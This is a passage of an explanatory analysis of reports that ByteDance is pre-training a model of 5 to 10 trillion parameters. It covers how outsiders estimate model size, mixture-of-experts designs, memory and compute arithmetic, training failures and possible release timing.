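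Thompson, who maintains a table of model sizes, says that an entry of "2T" means between 1 trillion and 3 trillion parameters. With the same proportional margin, an estimate of 8 trillion for Mythos 5 would mean 4 trillion to 12 trillion, which covers the whole range reported for ByteDance's model.

**Knowledge tests.** A model has to store facts somewhere, and it cannot work out the founding year of an obscure museum by reasoning. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, used this to estimate size from outside. Li wrote 1,400 questions in seven grades of obscurity, from well-known facts to the research field of little-cited computer scientists, and put them to 93 open-weight models whose sizes are public. The share of correct answers rose steadily with the logarithm of the parameter count, approximately along the line

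accuracy = 0.159 × log₁₀(N) + 0.242

where N is the number of parameters in billions. To size a closed model, Li measures its accuracy and solves for N. Fable 5 answered 80.5% correctly, which gives about 3.5 trillion parameters.

Li tested the method by leaving out each open model in turn and predicting its size from the others. The prediction was within a factor of two for 72% of the models and within a factor of three for 86%. The 90% range for Fable 5 therefore runs from 1.1 trillion to 11.2 trillion parameters, which includes all three figures in circulation. On Li's line, only about three percentage points of accuracy separate a model with 5 trillion parameters from one with 8 trillion.

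Factors other than size can move the score by more than that. Li's line puts Opus 4.8 at 236 billion parameters and Opus 4.6, two releases earlier, at about 1.3 trillion. Li attributes the difference to the later releases declining to answer more often. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 17.3 points higher when it could reason before answering. On Li's line, a gap that large corresponds to a twelvefold difference in size. V4-Pro was also the largest model used to fit the line, so every estimate above 1.6 trillion is an extrapolation.

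Revisions to the paper's estimates are a further reason for caution. Its first version estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters. Benjamin and Lawrence reran Li's code and found that, contrary to the paper's description, it raised negative scores to zero, which raised small models' scores and inflated the size estimates for large ones. They also flagged 131 of the questions as ambiguous or wrong, many because several researchers shared a name. Correcting both problems lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion. They presented this figure as evidence of how much the estimate depends on the method, not as the model's true size. Li has since revised the scoring and removed 89 questions, and the paper's estimate is now 4.7 trillion.

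Musk's remark about Grok allows a rough check of Li's estimates. If Grok 5's 6 trillion parameters are double the size of Grok 3 and Grok 4, those models have about 3 trillion each. Li's estimates are 2.1 trillion and 2.0 trillion, about a third too low but well inside the stated range.

The two approaches can give very different estimates. For o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024, Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch AI estimated about 200 billion parameters and said this could easily be off by a factor of two. Thompson had reached the same number. The first version of Li's paper gave 3.5 trillion, more than 17 times as many. At least one of these estimates was off by far more than its author's margin of error.

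**Leaks.** The 14-trillion figure comes from files that appeared on Hugging Face, a website where developers publish open models. 新智元's *Anthropic 14万亿参数神级模型泄露！6个月内杀死视频、图像模型* (2026) reported that the files described an Anthropic model with 1,224 experts and 7.72 terabytes of weights. These numbers are consistent with each other because they imply about 4.4 bits per parameter, and developers store some large models at roughly four bits. But a forger could easily have made them consistent. Although its headline announced a leak, 新智元 acknowledged that nobody had independently verified that the weights were Anthropic's.

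A parameter count on Hugging Face proves little, because the site calculates a model's size from the labels at the top of its files and does not read the contents. The creator of *vacuum-16t*, another upload to the site, describes it as a model of 16.5 trillion parameters "that contains nothing". It cannot answer a question, but it has a higher parameter count than any model in the table above because its creator labelled 3,841 blocks as having 65,536 rows and 65,536 columns each.

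### As large as Mythos, so as capable as Mythos?

Headlines that moved from the size of ByteDance's model to its ability relied on an argument that nobody spelled out. It needs four premises:

1. ByteDance's finished model will have about 10 trillion parameters.
2. Mythos 5 has a similar number.
3. Two models with the same total do a similar amount of computation on each token.
4. Models that match in size and computation also match in ability.

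The two August reports put ByteDance's model between 5 trillion and 10 trillion parameters. The estimates above for Anthropic's Mythos 5 run from 3.5 trillion to 10 trillion. ByteDance's model could therefore be anywhere from half the size of Mythos 5 to almost three times as large, and the margins of error around each estimate widen that range further.

#### The same total, different computation

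Suppose two developers each build a mixture-of-experts model with 10 trillion parameters. The first model activates the same share of its parameters as K3, or about 370 billion per token. The second activates one in eight, or 1.25 trillion. Both developers can truthfully advertise 10 trillion parameters, but the second model does more than three times as much arithmetic per token.

The two models would probably know a similar number of facts. Among the 41 mixture-of-experts models Li tested, total parameters predicted accuracy on the knowledge questions better (R² = 0.67) than active parameters did (R² = 0.41). R² runs from 0 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect one. On tasks that require working something out, such as finding a fault in a long program, the model with more active parameters should do better if the developers trained them equally well.

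Chinese developers have so far kept the active share low, at 3.7% in K3, 3.2% in K2 and 3.1% in V4-Pro. K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token, according to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks how efficiently models run. If ByteDance's model follows the same pattern, it will have between 300 billion and 400 billion active parameters. Anthropic has not published an active count for Mythos 5, so nobody outside the company can compare the two models on active parameters, the comparison that matters most for computation.

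#### Using the same layers more than once

A model can also do more computation without having more parameters. An ordinary language model passes each token through a stack of layers once. A looped model passes it through the same layers several times, so a stack of 24 layers used four times does about as much computation as 96 layers while storing the parameters of 24.

In October 2025, researchers in Seed Edge, the group for long-range work in ByteDance's Seed division, released the weights of a looped model called Ouro. 邓 and 张 mention reports from almost a year later that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used a similar design, but they do not identify those reports, so the claim about Astra is weak evidence.

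Looping makes parameter counts even harder to compare. A looped model with 2.5 trillion parameters that used every layer four times would do roughly as much computation per token as an ordinary 10-trillion-parameter model of the same design. Its capacity to store facts would not quadruple, though, because reusing layers adds no parameters. No report says that ByteDance used looping in its new model, but if it did, the parameter count would understate how much computation the model does.

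#### The same size, different ability

The last premise is false even when the sizes are known. According to Musk, Grok 3 and Grok 4 are the same size, but Grok 4 was clearly stronger, largely because xAI trained it with far more reinforcement learning.

OpenAI learned a similar lesson from GPT-4.5, which it released in February 2025 as its largest model so far, without giving a parameter count. Developers paid $75 per million input tokens, 30 times the price of GPT-4o. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-4.5 did much better than GPT-4o on short factual questions, but the small reasoning model o3-mini easily beat it at competition mathematics and programming. Size had improved GPT-4.5's knowledge, but OpenAI had not yet trained it to reason step by step, as it had o3-mini. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from its service for developers that July.

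GPT-4.5 came out at an early stage in the use of reasoning training, and its results don't show that large models fail. *Behold Mythos!*, in the newsletter The Batch, reported that Fable 5 topped the Intelligence Index, a combined score from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, when it came out. Most observers take Fable 5 to be very large, though the article listed its parameter count among the things Anthropic had not disclosed. Anthropic's later Claude Opus 5 was cheaper to run and better at many tasks, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. The lower cost may reflect a smaller model, in which case Anthropic overtook Fable 5 within months without adding parameters.

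Developers' advertising now reflects this. When Musk presented Grok 4.5 in July, he promoted its ability, speed and cost. In a post that Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quoted, he called it "an Opus-class model, but faster, more token-efficient and lower cost". "Opus-class" here describes the model's performance, not its parameter count.

Size still matters, because a larger model will generally be better than a smaller one if a developer trains both with equal skill and enough good data. If ByteDance matched Anthropic in data, training methods and post-training, a ByteDance model as large as Mythos should be as capable. But in December Zhu Wenjia, the Seed manager, conceded that ByteDance was still clearly behind OpenAI and Anthropic, according to 邓 and 张.

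### What size does buy

The clearest benefit is memory for facts. 凤凰网科技, summarising the Financial Times, said the parameter count sets the upper limit on how much information a model can store, though data quality and training methods also affect what it can do. The studies that Li cites put that limit at between 2 and 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. At that rate, a model with 10 trillion parameters could hold 20 trillion to 40 trillion bits, or 2.5 to 5 terabytes, compared with 0.7 to 1.4 terabytes for K3. Specifying an exact founding year within the last five centuries or so takes about 9 bits.

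This is an upper limit, which a model reaches only if its training data repeats the facts often enough for the model to learn them. Common facts don't need that much capacity, since even small models can name the capital of France. The additional parameters store facts that appear on only a few web pages.

Li's line predicts that a model the size of K3 would answer 79% of the questions correctly, one with 5 trillion parameters (LatePost's figure) 83%, and one with 10 trillion (the Financial Times's figure) 88%. Doubling the size again would add about another five percentage points. These are rough estimates, because they extend the line well beyond the models Li used to draw it and assume that ByteDance trains its model about as well as the makers of those models trained theirs.

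Willison's test illustrates the difference. Without a search engine, Opus 4.8 named a handful of Willison's software projects and said it had no reliable list. Fable 5 produced a much longer list with approximate release dates, and GPT-5.5 listed even more. Willison had previously argued that such knowledge hardly matters because a model can look things up, but he could imagine that a programming model with deeper knowledge of current software libraries would work more effectively.

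Recalling more facts does not make a model better at recognising when it lacks an answer. *Behold Mythos!* reported that Fable 5 came first in Artificial Analysis's test of factual recall but 15th in a related test of how often models admit they lack an answer instead of inventing one.

The advantage in stored facts may last longer than an advantage in reasoning. Newer models reason better than older ones of the same size because developers keep improving their methods. Li found almost no such trend in factual recall among 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026, after accounting for size. Benjamin and Lawrence, who criticised much else in the paper, tried several ways to overturn this result and could not. A competitor with a better training recipe might therefore match a 10-trillion-parameter model at mathematics with a much smaller one, but would struggle to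 match its factual recall without giving the smaller model a search engine.

Seed's case for a larger model goes beyond factual knowledge. According to 邓 and 张's summary, Zhu argued that more parameters would make the next model better at learning and let it capture "sparse high-value signals" in the training data. One possible explanation is that pre-training reduces the average loss, so a pattern that appears in millions of documents influences the parameters far more than one that appears in fifty. Common patterns take up most of a small model's capacity, but a larger model has room left for rare ones, which might include an unusual method of proof or the way an expert diagnoses a fault in an uncommon machine.

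Li's results support part of this argument, since the largest open models do recall rare facts that smaller ones miss. But Li deliberately left out questions that a model could answer by reasoning, so the results don't show whether larger models are also better at applying rare skills, such as a method of proof. Zhu gave no experimental results for such skills. Zhu also said that training at this scale is worthwhile only with much more high-quality data, so adding parameters alone would not produce the benefit Seed wants.

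### The memory needed to run it

Whatever ByteDance gains from a model this large, it has to keep all the parameters in the memory of its chips while the model is in use. At one byte per parameter, a common format, the sum is

10 trillion parameters × 1 byte = 10 terabytes

10,000 gigabytes ÷ 80 gigabytes per chip = 125 chips

The Nvidia H100, a chip that many AI companies have used, has 80 gigabytes of memory. Together, the 125 chips would hold one copy of the model. Each would store only a small part, so they would have to exchange data constantly.

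The number of chips depends on how precisely ByteDance stores each parameter. It doubles to 250 at two bytes per parameter and falls to 63 at four bits, or half a byte. Moonshot released K3 in a four-bit format, so its 2.8 trillion parameters take up about 1.4 terabytes and need 18 chips. Lower precision saves memory at some risk to quality, because each parameter is rounded more coarsely. A model with 5 trillion parameters, LatePost's figure, would need half as many chips as one with 10 trillion in the same format.

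Using a mixture of experts does not reduce this requirement, because the idle experts take up memory too.

The chips also need working memory for each conversation. As the model reads, it saves intermediate results for every token so that it does not have to process the whole text again before writing each new word. The amount varies greatly with the design. At 100 kilobytes per token, a one-million-token conversation, the longest that K3 accepts, would take up 100 gigabytes, more than one H100 can hold. A hundred such conversations at once would need as much memory as the parameters.

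Most conversations are far shorter, and one copy of the model can serve many people at the same time, so the cost per user depends on how busy the chips are. ByteDance has an advantage over a small company because Doubao's traffic could keep a large group of chips occupied all day. ByteDance would still have little reason to use such a model for simple questions that a smaller one answers equally well. If it published the weights, a university would need 63 of its own H100s just to load the model at four bits.

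## How far along a model in pre-training is

If ByteDance was pre-training a model in August 2026, it was using chips to adjust the model's parameters on a large body of text. That model could have been a small trial version. A full-sized one would still have had to finish pre-training, go through post-training and safety testing, and be approved for release. Developers have abandoned or cut back large models at several of these stages.

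### Trial runs

A run on tens of thousands of chips costs too much to use for experiments, so developers experiment on small models and extrapolate. They train several models of increasing size by the same method and fit a curve such as

loss = c + a × C^(−b)

where C is the amount of computation, c is the loss that no amount of computation would remove, and a and b describe how quickly the rest falls. Suppose c is 1.7 and the rest is 0.80 for the smallest model, 0.64 with ten times the computation and 0.51 with a hundred times. Each tenfold increase removes a fifth of what remains. At 10,000 times the computation, the rest should be 0.80 × 0.8⁴, or about 0.33, and the loss about 2.03.

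OpenAI described this method in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Shortly after the main training run began, the company accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation.

Developers also use trial runs to choose settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much the parameters change at each step. In *Tensor Programs V* (2022), Yang, Hu and colleagues tuned these settings on a model with 40 million parameters and transferred them to one with 6.7 billion. The tuning took 7% as much compute as pre-training the larger model, which outperformed the published GPT-3 model of the same size.

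A ByteDance paper gives an example of such experiments. It covers Cola2, a language model that drafts a compressed outline of what it will write and then turns the outline into words. ByteDance researchers released the model's weights in November 2026. They compared several ways of training it. With the part that produces the outline frozen, the model scored 47.6%. Training both parts together raised the score to 53.5%, and training that part to predict the text ahead raised it to 58.2%. The researchers used about 346 billion tokens and described the model as far from fully trained.

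钛媒体, which reported these results in a November commentary, presented the paper as a roadmap for the 10-trillion-parameter model. Its argument relies mainly on the views of Zeng Yan, who leads the project and shares Zhang Yiming's belief in scale. That argument does not establish that the large model uses Cola2's method.

A developer may shrink a project before it starts if the curve from its trial runs predicts too small a gain for the extra cost. ByteDance has had a similar debate about the size of Seedance, its series of video-generating models. At a team dinner in late 2025, according to 钛媒体, Zeng proposed that the next model should have at least 200 billion parameters. Some colleagues thought 100 billion was safer. Wu Yonghui, the head of Seed, and Zhou Chang, who oversaw the video work, backed the larger size at a formal review.

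In that case the managers chose the size before the main run, as is usual. The large language model would be 25 to 50 times bigger than the video model, so choosing the wrong size would cost far more.

### The main run

Once the main run starts, most of the work is keeping the chips going. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours, in 54 days of training a 405-billion-parameter model on about 16,000 chips. A single failed chip can halt the whole run because each chip needs results from the others.

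Engineers therefore save checkpoints, which are copies of everything needed to resume training. In a common set-up, a checkpoint holds each parameter and two running averages that guide its next adjustment. Each of these three numbers takes four bytes, so a checkpoint for 10 trillion parameters takes 120 terabytes.

After a failure, the engineers replace the faulty machine, load the last checkpoint and repeat the lost work. If they save every 30 minutes, a failure costs 15 minutes of work on average. With another ten minutes to restart and a failure every 185 minutes, the share of time lost is

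(15 + 10) ÷ 185 ≈ 14%

Doubling the number of chips roughly halves the time between failures, and the loss rises to about 27% unless the engineers save more often or restart faster.

ByteDance has dealt with restarts before. Its engineers built the MegaScale training system in 2023, and their 2024 paper describes a run of several weeks on more than 10,000 chips that restarted over 100 times. Restarts are therefore not a sign that a project is failing.

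A run can also go wrong while every chip is working. The loss sometimes jumps, which engineers call a spike, and may not come down again by itself. Google's engineers saw about 20 spikes while training PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model, in 2022. Each time, they restarted from a checkpoint about 100 steps before the spike and skipped the next few hundred batches of data. Developers have become better at preventing spikes, and Moonshot reported none in training Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens. But K2 has a tenth as many parameters as the Financial Times reported for ByteDance's model, and some kinds of instability appear only in larger models.

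Companies sometimes abandon a training run partway, as the short-video company Kuaishou did with a larger version of its video model Kling, according to 晚点LatePost. In 2025, many developers thought further pre-training of video models would bring little and had moved their effort to post-training. ByteDance's Seedance team kept enlarging its model, and Seedance 2.0 did very well when it came out in February 2026. This success made ByteDance more willing to take risks on larger models, though 晚点LatePost warned that language models are harder to scale. Seedance has only a dozen or so core algorithm staff, whereas a very large language model needs far more varied data and close cooperation among departments.

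### Post-training, testing and release

The best-known large model to fail after pre-training is Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth. When Meta announced it in April 2025, Behemoth had almost 2 trillion parameters, 288 billion of them active, and was still in training. Meta already claimed that it beat GPT-4.5 and other leading models on several science and mathematics tests.

In May 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had delayed the release of Behemoth because its engineers were struggling to improve the model enough. By July, according to the New York Times, Meta had finished training Behemoth on its data, but the model performed poorly in internal tests and the teams had stopped running new tests. Meta did not release it that year, despite the full pre-training run and good early scores.

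Meta had used Behemoth to help train Maverick, a smaller model that it did release, so the work was not entirely wasted. ByteDance could similarly use a 10-trillion-parameter model to improve Doubao without customers using the larger model directly. Outsiders might then see only a smaller product.

Grok 5 is a more recent case of delay. Musk announced it a year ago and xAI has still not released it, though that does not mean the company has abandoned it. Even a public announcement from the head of the company did not guarantee a release within a year, and ByteDance has made no such announcement.

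Safety testing can delay a finished model's release or limit who may use it. Testers look for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, and for ways around the model's refusals. Anthropic restricted Mythos 5 to approved organisations for this kind of reason. Since August 2023, China has also required a security assessment and an algorithm filing for public AI services that could influence opinion. A company that completes these steps may still decide that the model costs too much to run for the customers it would attract.

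### Why the size could still be open

The Financial Times reported that training had begun and that ByteDance would decide the model's exact size later. These statements seem to conflict, because a model must have some number of parameters before training starts. There are three ways they could both be true.

**The runs may still have been trials.** This reading best reconciles the Financial Times' report with LatePost's. It would also explain why the model's size was undecided, because ByteDance would choose it based on the small models' results.

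**Several sizes were in training.** In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on the same data in the same order. ByteDance could do the same with two or three large models and keep the best. However, training both a 5-trillion and a 10-trillion-parameter model would take about one and a half times as much computation as training the larger one alone, if both used the same data and the same share of active parameters. Smaller models could largely settle the comparison with far less computation.

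**ByteDance planned to change the size during training.** Engineers can enlarge a model without losing what it has learned. Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens (2015), in *Net2Net*, did so by copying units inside a network. If a unit produces the value h and passes it on with weight w, the engineer can replace it with two identical units that each have weight w/2. The next layer receives

(w/2) × h + (w/2) × h = w × h

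so the output stays the same at first. With further training, and a little added noise to tell them apart, the two copies can learn different things.

Xiang Li, Yiqun Yao and colleagues (2023) grew a large language model, *FLM-101B*, in this way, from 16 billion parameters to 51 billion and then to 101 billion. Most of the training took place at the smallest size, where each token takes the least computation.

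A mixture-of-experts model can grow by adding experts. In the earlier example, with 64 experts and 660 billion parameters, copying every expert once would raise the total to 1.3 trillion. If the router still picked two experts per token, the number of active parameters would not change. The router would have to learn to send different tokens to the two copies, or the extra parameters would add nothing.

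Engineers can also shrink a model by pruning it, which means removing its least useful parts. In *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (2024), Muralidharan and colleagues pruned a 15-billion-parameter model to 8 billion and 4 billion parameters. They then retrained the smaller models with up to 40 times fewer tokens than training from scratch would have taken. So "as many as 10 trillion" could describe a large first version that ByteDance expected to cut down. But all of these experiments used models at least 50 times smaller than LatePost's minimum of 5 trillion, and none of the reports mentions growing or pruning.

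The reports are most consistent with trial runs, and Seed's reorganisation later in August supports this reading. DoNews reported the reorganisation on 19 August, a day before TechNode. According to an item on the trading platform Webull, apparently machine-translated from Chinese, Seed merged its separate data teams for text, programming, visual understanding and speech into the new Pretrain Data department. The department was to prepare data for a new "Omni" model, which would handle text, images and sound together, and for pre-training the "oversized" model.

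If Seed was still assembling the people who would prepare the data, the main run had probably not begun two weeks earlier. It may have, though, because developers can start with the data they have and add better data later. Many save their best data for the end of a run.

The item also lists the Omni model and the oversized model separately, which could mean there are several models, but the two may be the same project. According to 钛媒体, ByteDance wants its next model to be an Omni model, and the reorganisation turned Zhou Chang's visual-understanding department into a data team within the language-model group. The commentary argued that a model of 5 or 10 trillion parameters rules out having a separate data team and post-training team for each type of material.

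### What ByteDance has said and released since

Zhu Wenjia's speech in December is the only public statement from Seed's management about the next model's size. Zhu, who is responsible for post-training, spoke at the award ceremony for ByteDance's scholarships for young researchers. 钛媒体's *字节公开AGI自研路线* (2026) dates the ceremony to 4 December, but 邓 and 张 published their account on the evening of the 3rd, so the earlier date must be right.

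In the text that 王 reproduced, Zhu called the larger size an aim that ByteDance hoped to reach by concentrating its limited resources. According to 邓 and 张's summary, computing power, data, training stability and efficiency would also have to improve considerably. Zhu said Seed had been exploring larger runs in 2026, and had also worked on low-precision training and gained engineering experience.

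This sounds more like preparation than a run that had been going for four months. But Zhu was speaking to students at a public event and had good reason to be vague about an unreleased product. So the speech is weak evidence that the main run had not started, and no evidence that ByteDance had dropped the plan. Zhu said that Seed had to get scaling right even if that made it slower and more expensive.

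Seed has continued to release other models:

- On 9 November ByteDance released Seedream 5.5, which generates and edits images, according to 钛媒体's *字节跳动发布豆包图像模型Seedream 5.5*.
- On 1 December it released Seed TTS 3.0, which turns text into speech in more than 100 languages, as 第一财经's *火山引擎推出新一代豆包语音合成模型Seed TTS 3.0* (2026) reported.

Neither is a general language model, and neither announcement included a parameter count. ByteDance's newest main series of language models appears to be Seed 2.1, from June. The company was still promoting Doubao 2.1 Lite, a light version for frequent use, in its office assistant on 12 November, according to 每经网's *豆包工作接入更多模型 并推出限时额度优惠* (2026). Seed 2.1 came about four months after Seed 2.0, and by 6 December more than five months had passed without a successor. That gap is too short to show that releases have slowed, though it might mean that Seed has moved people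 and chips to the larger model.

### When the model could appear

If pre-training takes the typical three to six months, the finishing date depends on when the main run started, which nobody has reported.

| Start of the main run | End after three months | End after six months |
|---|---|---|
| Early July 2026 | Early October 2026 | Early January 2027 |
| 7 August 2026 | Early November 2026 | Early February 2027 |
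| Early October 2026 | Early January 2027 | Early April 2027 |
| Early December 2026 | Early March 2027 | Early June 2027 |

If the run was under way by the time of the report, the first two rows apply. If ByteDance was still running trials in August, one of the later rows is more likely. A serious failure or a change in the model's size could push any of these dates back.

Post-training and testing follow pre-training. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later, in March 2023. At that pace, a run that began on 7 August would lead to a release between June and September 2027. Developers now often move faster, and if the further work took two months, the release would fall between January and April 2027. ByteDance's record suggests the later dates, since 晚点LatePost reported that the Seedance team spent nearly a year optimising Seedance 2.0, a far smaller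 model. Zhang also told Seed's staff in July that he could accept its models lagging behind the industry for a while, so the staff may feel less pressure to release quickly.

ByteDance's silence in early December therefore reveals very little. Suppose a reader in August thought the project equally likely to succeed or fail, and that a successful project had a 5% chance of producing a release by 6 December. With no release by that date, the reader's probability of success should fall only to

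0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 1) ≈ 49%

The same silence would be more informative by late 2027. By then, even a model that started pre-training in December 2026 and finished in six months would be nearly due for release, assuming its post-training took as long as GPT-4's.

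## The computation and data such a model needs

A standard rule of thumb gives the amount of computation in pre-training:

computation ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The result is in FLOP. A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. A reader can use this rule to convert a parameter count into months of work on a given number of chips. ByteDance has not published how many active parameters or training tokens its next model has, so the estimates below rest on assumptions.

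### Where the six comes from

For each token the model reads, a chip multiplies each parameter it uses by an incoming number and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations per parameter. The chip then works backwards from the error in the prediction, called the loss, to calculate how it depends on each parameter and on each intermediate result. Each of these two calculations takes about two more operations per parameter.

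The rule counts only active parameters, because inactive experts do no arithmetic. It counts a token each time the developer trains on it, including repeats. It leaves out some smaller computations, such as relating each token to all the earlier ones in a long text. It also excludes trial runs, failed runs and post-training.

Moonshot published both inputs for its K2 model. *Kimi K2* gives 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion tokens, so

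6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion ≈ 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP

### Two models with 10 trillion parameters

If ByteDance set aside 30,000 chips for the run and each did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, together they would do 1.2 × 10¹⁹.

A mixture of experts with 300 billion active parameters, trained on 100 trillion tokens, would need

6 × 300 billion × 100 trillion = 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP

1.8 × 10²⁶ ÷ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ = 1.5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 174 days

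A dense model, which uses all 10 trillion parameters for every token, would need far more if ByteDance trained it on 200 trillion tokens:

6 × 10 trillion × 200 trillion = 1.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP

1.2 × 10²⁸ ÷ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ = 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years

Both models have 10 trillion parameters, but the dense one takes 67 times as much computation because it processes twice as many tokens and has about 33 times as many active parameters.

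The assumption of 300 billion active parameters, or 3% of the total, is close to what Chinese developers have done. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* gives more exact parameter counts for K3, which put its active share at 3.75%. At that share, ByteDance's model would have about 375 billion active parameters. The table shows how the estimate changes with the number of active parameters and other inputs.

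| Model | Active parameters | Tokens | Computation (FLOP) | Time on 30,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2, as published | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 3 days |
| 5 trillion parameters, K3's active share | 187 billion | 100 trillion | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 108 days |
| 10 trillion, mixture of experts | 300 billion | 100 trillion | 1.8 × 10²⁶ | 174 days |
| 10 trillion, K3's active share | 375 billion | 100 trillion | 2.2 × 10²⁶ | 217 days |
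| 10 trillion, K2 with parameters and tokens × 10 | 320 billion | 155 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁶ | 287 days |
| 10 trillion, dense | 10 trillion | 200 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁸ | 32 years |

### What a run of three to six months implies

Pre-training typically takes three to six months, in which time 30,000 chips would do between 0.9 × 10²⁶ and 1.9 × 10²⁶ operations. That is enough to train a model with 300 billion active parameters on roughly 50 trillion to 105 trillion tokens. With the same computation, a dense model with 10 trillion parameters could be trained on only 1.6 trillion to 3.2 trillion tokens.

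ByteDance trained a much smaller model, Seed-OSS, on far more text than that. Seed-OSS has 36 billion parameters and its training data came to 12 trillion tokens, according to AI小小将 (2025), in *超过Qwen,字节首次开源大模型Seed-OSS*. A developer would be unlikely to build a model almost 300 times larger and train it on a quarter of the text.

Adding more chips would not make training the dense model practical either. ByteDance would need about 1.9 million chips of the assumed speed to finish training it in six months. One of the largest known AI data centres, which Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 Nvidia H100s, according to Epoch AI.

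A developer also would not simply let a training run take as long as it needs. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* treats one year as the practical limit for a run under current conditions. Because chips and training methods keep improving, a developer that starts later can overtake one whose run goes on too long.

If ByteDance's model trains for the typical duration, it is almost certainly a mixture of experts with no more than a few hundred billion active parameters, unless ByteDance has several times as many chips for it as assumed here. At LatePost's lower figure of 5 trillion parameters, a run on 100 trillion tokens would finish well within that time. At 10 trillion parameters, with the same share active as in K3, the run would take about seven months.

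### Whether 30,000 chips is a plausible number

The figure of 30,000 GPUs is untraceable, but it is still reasonable to use in calculations. *MegaScale* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes how ByteDance trained language models on more than 10,000 GPUs, and Moonshot reportedly used 20,000 for K3. A company of ByteDance's size could plausibly use 30,000 for its largest model.

The chips would also have enough memory. Thirty thousand chips with 80 gigabytes each hold 2,400 terabytes. That is 20 times the size of a checkpoint for this model, which leaves ample room for the intermediate results of training.

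None of this confirms the figure. The 174 days happen to fall just inside the six-month limit, but 15,000 chips training on half as many tokens would take just as long. The speed of 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip is also an assumption. It assumes that 40% of an H100's capacity goes into useful work, out of about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit format common in training. With chips half as fast, ByteDance would need 60,000 of them to finish in the same time.

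### Comparison with the largest known runs

Epoch AI lists the training run for xAI's Grok 4 (July 2025) as the largest known, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The mixture-of-experts model with 300 billion active parameters would need a little over a third of that, and the dense model would need 24 times as much as Grok 4.

Grok 4's record for training computation is probably out of date. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that trend continued, the largest runs reached about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by July 2026. ByteDance's mixture-of-experts model would then need only about a fourteenth as much computation as the largest run of its time, even if it held the record for parameters. Companies no longer publish enough information for outsiders to list the largest runs.

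Two things narrow that gap. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 covers both pre-training and reinforcement learning, and xAI used an unusually large amount of the latter. Developers also get more from each operation than they did a year ago. Moonshot AI reports that K3 is about 2.5 times as efficient to scale as K2. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* explains that this means K3 reaches the same loss with about 40% as many operations. If ByteDance had made similar progress, 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP would achieve the same loss as 4.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP with K2's methods.

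### How much text a model should read

With a given amount of computation, a developer can train a larger model on less text or a smaller model on more. Until 2022 most developers chose larger models. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They found that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter.

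DeepMind checked the result with a new model, Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its earlier model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. By the formula, the two took about the same amount of computation to train: 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP for Chinchilla and 5.0 × 10²³ for Gopher. Chinchilla did better on most tests, although it was a quarter of the size.

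Developers no longer aim for the Chinchilla ratio of about 20 training tokens per parameter. That ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but it leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards. A company that expects heavy use will often train a smaller model on more tokens, because each answer then costs less to produce. ByteDance trained Seed-OSS on about 330 tokens per parameter.

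The ratio also came from dense models. For a mixture of experts, it gives 200 trillion tokens if applied to all 10 trillion parameters, but only 6 trillion if applied to 300 billion active parameters.

Moonshot trained K2 on 15.5 tokens per total parameter, which looks close to Chinchilla's ratio, but on 484 tokens per active parameter. In *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025), Abnar, Shah and colleagues found that, with computation held constant, as a model becomes sparser (uses a smaller share of its parameters for each token), the best design has more total parameters but fewer active ones. With fewer active parameters, each token takes less computation, so the model can be trained on more text with the same total computation.

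A sparse model therefore needs much more data than the old rule suggests for its active parameter count, though no single ratio fits every design. Moonshot changed its ratio for K3 because, according to Neurohive, changes to the architecture also change the best training settings. A model with 300 billion active parameters and 100 trillion training tokens would have about 330 tokens per active parameter, fewer than K2 had. A total of 100 trillion tokens is a moderate assumption by recent Chinese practice.

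### The 200-trillion-token estimate

In the December speech, Zhu Wenjia estimated that the leading foreign labs pre-train on nearly 200 trillion tokens, several times as many as Chinese companies use. At least half of those tokens might be synthetic, or written by models. Zhu said a lab might have to generate about 1,000 trillion tokens to end up with 100 trillion synthetic ones, and the final set would need to contain plenty of good reasoning and logic.

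In the text that 王 reproduced, Zhu attributes the 200 trillion figure to conjecture within the industry, and 邓 and 张 also describe it that way. 第一财经 left out that attribution, so its readers could take the numbers for Seed's own estimates. The accounts also differ on the 1,000 trillion figure. In 王's text, it is the total amount generated, but 邓 and 张 wrote of 1,000T of "inference resources", which makes little sense as a unit. 王's version is probably what Zhu meant.

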